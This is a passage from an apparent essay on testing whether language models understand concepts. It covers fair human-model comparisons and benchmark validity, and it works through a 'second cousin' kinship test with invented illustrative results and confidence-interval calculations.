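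Comparing a machine's score with a human one can also mislead if the people had more help. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences in which several nested clauses separate a verb from the noun it must agree with. People did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no preparation. Millière and Rathkopf report that when Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompt in 2023, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

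The examples may have taught the models something instead of revealing what they already knew. But the people's training may have done the same, so the second comparison is fairer than the first, though neither shows what an unprepared subject would do. The table lists the differences a tester should look for.

| Condition | People often get | Models often get | A fair arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
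| Instructions | An explanation and a chance to ask | One prompt | The same text, tried out on both beforehand |
| Practice | Trial questions with feedback | None | The same trial questions and answers in the prompt |
| Time | Several minutes | A cap on written working | Several limits for each, with a score for every limit |
| Tools | Paper, or a board they can see | Nothing, or a program that does the work | Notes for both, and a calculator or program for both or neither |
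| Second chances | One attempt | The best of several attempts | The same number of attempts |
| Exclusions | Removal of inattentive participants | Removal of badly formatted answers | One rule, stated in advance, and a count of what it removed |

A tester may have a good reason to depart from the table. For example, a model that can't process images has to get a grid as text, and a person can't read tokens. The tester should report the reason next to the score and explain how the difference might have helped or hindered the model or the person. Saying that the model needed the change isn't enough, because a student could say the same about using a calculator in a test of mental arithmetic.

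The same conditions can put some subjects at a disadvantage, as the scrambled alphabet may have done to those that couldn't look back at it in the same way. The tester can check this by testing people with and without paper, and the model with and without a place to keep notes. If notes help the model far more than paper helps people, the version without notes was partly a test of the model's memory, and the score from that version isn't enough to judge whether the model sees the pattern.

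## A worked specification with numbers

This section applies these choices to one small test, designed from start to finish. The test checks the claim that a language model understands the relation "second cousin", which has an exact definition, so the right answers are not in dispute. No model has taken this test and its results below are invented, but the published studies are real.

### Evidence under stated conditions

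Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, argue that a test provides inductive evidence of understanding rather than defining it. They propose that a subject understands language under condition c if and only if, given the evidence of a test under c, an average observer assigns a probability above some threshold to the hypothesis that the subject understands. The condition covers things like the skill, the source of the material and the format of the answers. The people who rely on the test decide what they mean by understanding.

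The "if and only if" is hard to accept because it implies that a machine would stop understanding English if observers merely became more cautious. Sugawara and Tsugita do say they are describing how people come to know that a machine understands, not what understanding is, but their wording goes further. A tester can drop the "if and only if" and keep the idea of evidence under stated conditions.

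Because so much is left to the tester, researchers can pick whichever skills, scores and comparisons suit them. Sugawara and Tsugita therefore borrow the validity argument from educational testing, which divides the process from choosing questions to using the scores into six inferences. The tester has to give a reason for each inference and evidence for that reason. The table paraphrases six of the sixteen questions in their checklist.

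| Inference | A question from the checklist | In the second-cousin test |
|---|---|---|
| Domain definition: the tasks require the skill in question | Does the test describe its tasks in detail? | Random family trees of 10 to 40 people |
| Evaluation: the scores reflect how well subjects did | Are the items hard enough, and varied enough, to tell subjects apart? | Five sizes of tree |
| Generalization: a repeat would give similar scores | Are the results statistically significant? | An interval around every score |
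| Explanation: the skill accounts for the scores | Does the design prevent shortcuts? | Pairs of trees that differ in one link |
| Extrapolation: the scores match those on related tasks | Does the test include basic tasks as a check? | Naming someone's grandparent |
| Utilization: people can put the results to good use | Does the test encourage reports of practical matters, such as running cost? | The amount of written working per answer |

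Sugawara and Tsugita apply the scheme to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Systems that did well on it did much worse on similar questions about newspaper articles and product reviews, which is a problem for generalization. They also gave wrong answers when someone added a distracting sentence to the passage, which is a problem for explanation. Sugawara and Tsugita accept that one test may be unable to satisfy the whole checklist, but think it still helps to know which evidence is missing.

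For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78 per cent of the benchmarks had a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent had evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures what its makers say it does. A third included a comparison between models and people, 17 per cent had at least some questions drawn at random, and 16 per cent included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

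The review omits benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. Small differences between these percentages therefore mean little, but 16 per cent is still low.

Bean and colleagues also explain how a convenient source of questions can narrow the claim a test supports. AIME is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. For the same reason, a tester should not take family trees from a genealogy textbook, whose writers probably chose tidy ones.

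### The claim and the trees

Second cousins are the children of first cousins, so their nearest common ancestors are great-grandparents. Many English speakers also call a cousin's child a second cousin, so the tester has to decide whether to accept that meaning; this test excludes it. To avoid disputes, the tester lists one parent for each person and tells the subject to count no other relatives. Two people are then second cousins if their nearest common ancestor is exactly three generations above both.

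The full claim is that the model can distinguish second cousins from other relatives in more than 80 per cent of pairs of questions, on random family trees of 10 to 40 people described in English sentences. This claim is about using a concept correctly. It doesn't cover adoption or families in which two people are related in two ways, so a professional genealogist might want a harder test.

Software for making such trees already exists. Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) describe a program in *PhantomWiki* that generates random families of a chosen size and depth for each test, writes short articles about the people in them, and works out the answers by logic. They count a question about a nephew as two reasoning steps and one about a second cousin as five.

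With one listed parent each, ten named people can form a billion different trees with a single founder, and forty can form about 3 × 10^62. A subject therefore can't have stored the answers for most of the range. Invented names also stop it from recalling a real family, such as a royal one. Here is one tree of ten people, with children to the right of or below their parents:

```
Tarv
├─ Rell
│  ├─ Ibba ── Bim ── Clo
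│  └─ Orm
│     ├─ Dax ── Emmo
│     └─ Fenn
└─ Vosk
```

The subject reads this as nine sentences in random order, such as "Dax's parent is Orm", and has to say whether Clo and Emmo are second cousins. They are, because Rell is three generations above both.

### Pairs one link apart

The tester then changes one sentence so that the correct answer becomes no. Each change tests a different rival explanation. According to the first explanation, the machine says yes to any two relatives in the same generation. According to the second, it counts the links between the two people and says yes if there are six. According to the third, it uses the everyday meaning, a cousin's child. The wrong answers these explanations predict are in bold.

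| Change to the tree | Clo and Emmo are now | Same generation? | Six links apart? | A cousin's child? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Second cousins | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Dax's parent is Ibba, not Orm | First cousins | **Yes** | No | No |
| Ibba's parent is Vosk, not Rell | Third cousins | **Yes** | No | No |
| Emmo's parent is Orm, not Dax | First cousins once removed | No | No | **Yes** |
| Ibba's parent is Fenn, not Rell | First cousins twice removed | No | **Yes** | No |

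The test has 200 pairs, each consisting of an original tree and a changed one. There are 50 pairs for each kind of change, spread evenly over trees of 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 people. A subject earns a point only if it gets both trees in a pair right. A subject guessing at random scores 50 on average. One that follows the same-generation rule scores 100, the six-link rule 150 and the cousin's-child rule 0.

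A subject that combined the first two rules would never make a mistake, since only second cousins are both in the same generation and six links apart. The tester should count this combination as a correct method, even though few people would use it.

### Outputs, scoring and people

Yes-or-no answers provide the main score, but the subject also has two other tasks. In 50 more trees, it must add a child who would be a named person's second cousin. In the tree above, a second cousin for Clo would have to be a child of Dax or Fenn, so picking a parent at random from the ten people would be right one time in five. The subject also defines "second cousin" in ten separate sessions. A correct definition is weak evidence, but a wrong one would help explain other mistakes.

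The test then repeats all 200 pairs with an invented term. The subject reads that two people are "drellings" if their nearest common ancestor is exactly three generations above both, and has to say whether Clo and Emmo are drellings. A subject that relied on the words that usually appear near "second cousin" in English text should do worse here.

The tester gives the model each question in a new session, where it can write out its working but can't use tools. If an answer is badly formatted, the model gets one retry, and the tester reports the number of retries. Bean and colleagues recommend retries to separate trouble with the format from trouble with the task. The tester also asks a few easy questions about each tree, such as who Clo's grandparent is, to check that the model can read the tree.

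Eighty adults take the test with pen and paper, forty for each wording, and each person gets ten pairs. Suppose they get 70 per cent of the pairs right with "second cousin" and 85 per cent with "drelling". This gap would be unsurprising, because many people use "second cousin" to mean a cousin's child. The 85 per cent is then the better measure of how hard the relation is for people, since the 70 per cent partly measures vocabulary.

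Before anyone sees a result, the tester writes down what each outcome will mean:

- The result supports the claim if the subject gets at least 172 of the 200 pairs right, and at least 70 per cent for each kind of change and each size of tree.
- It counts against the claim if the subject gets 148 pairs or fewer, or at most 10 of the 50 pairs for any one kind of change.
- Anything else leaves the matter open.

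The 80 per cent in the claim is a judgement about how reliable a subject that understands should be, and another tester could choose a different figure. The scores 172 and 148 follow from it, because the 95 per cent interval lies entirely above 80 per cent at 172 and entirely below it at 148. A subject that would get 90 per cent of all such pairs right has about a 97 per cent chance of reaching 172.

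### What 176 out of 200 supports

Suppose that the model gets 176 pairs right, or 88 per cent. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for its success rate over the whole input range. With p for the observed share, n for the number of pairs and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.88 and n = 200, this is (0.8896 ± 0.0461) ÷ 1.0192, or about 83 to 92 per cent.

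The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here but can be very inaccurate with small samples. If a subject got all 50 pairs of one kind right, the formula would give an interval of 100 to 100 per cent, implying no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would be 93 to 100 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared such methods on simulated test results and found that, in small samples, only the Wilson interval and a Bayesian alternative contained the true value about as often as they should.

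All of the rivals' scores lie below 83 per cent, the highest being 75 for the six-link rule. But the total could still hide a weakness:

| Pairs right, out of 50 | First cousins | Third cousins | Once removed | Twice removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46 | 45 | 44 | 41 | 176 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 26 | 176 |

Model B fails only on pairs that the six-link rule gets wrong, so it may be using that rule about half the time. It falls below the 70 per cent minimum for that kind of change, and the verdict on it is open. Model A meets every minimum, provided its scores for the five tree sizes are also good enough.

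Suppose they are, and that Model A also gets 171 pairs right with "drelling" and completes 43 of the 50 trees. We could then conclude at most that, on trees like these, Model A would tell second cousins from four kinds of near miss more than 80 per cent of the time, and that none of the three simple rules explains its score. With the invented term, it did about as well as people, scoring 86 per cent to their 85. Searle's man with his rule book would do as well as Model A, so the result isn't evidence against Searle's argument.

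The next probe should check whether the score correlates with other scores as expected. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two signs that tests measure a common ability. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). A tester could give a dozen models the second-cousin pairs, a test on great-aunts and a test of copying long lists. If the second-cousin scores followed the copying scores more closely than the great-aunt scores, the second-cousin test would mostly be measuring careful copying.

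### Several pairs on one tree

The interval above assumes that each pair has its own tree. To save time, a tester might make only 40 trees and build five pairs on each. A model that misreads one tree may fail all five pairs built on it, so the results contain less information than 200 pairs with separate trees would.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) corrects for this with a clustered standard error. It starts with the square of the ordinary standard error and adds a term for items that share a tree:

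SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j on the same tree, where sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score. If scores on the same tree tend to be high or low together, the products in the sum are mostly positive and the error grows. Miller calls the correction a sliding scale. At one end, scores on a tree are unrelated and the correction has no effect. At the other, they always agree, so each tree counts as a single observation.

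For planning, a simpler formula is enough. With m pairs on each tree and a correlation of r between their results, the effective number of pairs is n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r). For 200 pairs, five to a tree, a score of 88 per cent then gives these intervals:

| Correlation within a tree | Effective number of pairs | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 83% to 92% |
| 0.25 | 100 | 80% to 93% |
| 0.5 | 67 | 78% to 94% |
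| 1 | 40 | 74% to 95% |

If the correlation is 0.5, the interval extends below 80 per cent, so 176 correct pairs would no longer support the claim. At a correlation of 1, the interval also includes the 75 per cent that the six-link rule predicts.

Corrections this large do occur. Miller analysed results from DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, and found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. Nine questions in DROP therefore gave about as much information as one independent question. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction was only 10 per cent, so testers have to estimate it from their own data. Testers can avoid this problem in the second-cousin test because a program can easily make a new tree for every pair. The two trees within a pair are nearly identical, but this is not a problem because the pair counts as one result.

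### Three other results

Suppose the same test had instead produced one of these three invented results. In each, the model defined "second cousin" correctly in all ten sessions.

| Result | Pairs right with "second cousin" | Pairs right with "drelling" | Where the "second cousin" points came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good definitions, poor use | 104 | 101 | 99 from the two "removed" changes, 5 from the other two |
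| Success on small trees only | 140 | 137 | 113 of 120 on trees of up to 20 people, 27 of 80 on larger ones |
| Failure with one wording | 176 | 118 | All kinds of change and all sizes |

The first result counts against the claim. The model's scores closely match what the same-generation rule would produce, which is all 100 pairs right for the two "removed" changes and none for the others. At most, the results show that the model can state the definition but mostly answers as if any two relatives in the same generation were second cousins. Its wrong answers are potemkins if one accepts the definition as a keystone.

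The tester should next ask about siblings and fourth cousins, because a model following this rule should classify both as second cousins. If it rejects siblings, it may be using a narrower rule, such as "any cousins of the same generation". The tester should also ask for the nearest common ancestor of Clo and Emmo. A model that can't find that ancestor may have trouble searching the tree, whether or not it has the concept of a second cousin.

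If the model succeeds only on small trees, the total of 140 counts against the claim as written. The result shows at most that the model can pick out second cousins in random trees of up to 20 people. If the tester chose the cut-off after seeing the scores, even this conclusion is provisional, and the tester should confirm it on a fresh set of trees.

One experiment shows how failures on large family trees can mislead. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (So, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, had to find all the grandsons in a family. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls for both missed and false relations, was 0.92 with 20 people and 0 with 40. But the model had to answer with a grid that had a row and a column for each person, which meant 1,600 cells for 40 people, and any incomplete or malformed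 grid scored zero. When asked only which people had a sister, it still scored 0.89 with 40 people. The researchers attributed the collapse mainly to limits on output length.

In a large tree, the model has to find the six links between second cousins among more sentences, and it may run out of room for its working. The answer is still one word and there are still six links, so neither answer length nor the difficulty of the relation can explain failures in the second-cousin test. The next probe is a ten-person tree with 30 unrelated people added to the text. If the model fails here too, it probably has trouble finding the relevant sentences. If it succeeds, the tester should look at what else changes in large trees, such as the number of branches.

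The third model passes on the original wording but does far worse with "drelling". Suppose it got 62 pairs right only with the ordinary term and 4 only with the invented one. If the wording made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal, so the gap is clear evidence of an effect.

*The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026) found a similar effect in current models. Pashby gave four models 500 kinship problems in two forms. One used ordinary words, and the other used invented terms for "parent", "sibling" and "married", with a definition of each. All four models did better with the ordinary words. The gap ranged from 5.4 percentage points for Qwen3.8-Max to 35.6 for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Most of Qwen3.8-Max's gap came from problems about great-aunts and great-uncles. Without those, it was 1.4 points and could easily have been chance.

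The gap almost disappeared in the three smaller models when they could use up to 512 tokens to reason before answering. On a harder set of problems, Gemma 4 31B had a gap of 35.6 points when it answered in its own words and 0.4 points when it chose a letter from a list. Pashby concludes that the models' ability to use these relations depends on how a problem is presented. He accepts that a model might have a sound general method but misinterpret the invented terms before applying it.

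The strongest conclusion about the third model is that it can use the relation when a question calls it "second cousin" but can't reliably apply it from a new definition. The broader claim that the model can work from any clear definition therefore doesn't hold. Its low score on the "drelling" questions may partly reflect an auxiliary demand, since those questions are longer and require the model to keep track of a new word.

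Next, the tester can add the same definition to the "second cousin" questions. If the score stays near 176, the extra length isn't causing the low "drelling" score. The tester can then have the model restate each "drelling" question in its own words before answering. A large improvement would suggest that the model could already use the relation but did not connect it with the new word. If the score stays low even when the restatements are accurate, the model's success on the "second cousin" questions probably depended partly on the ordinary phrase.
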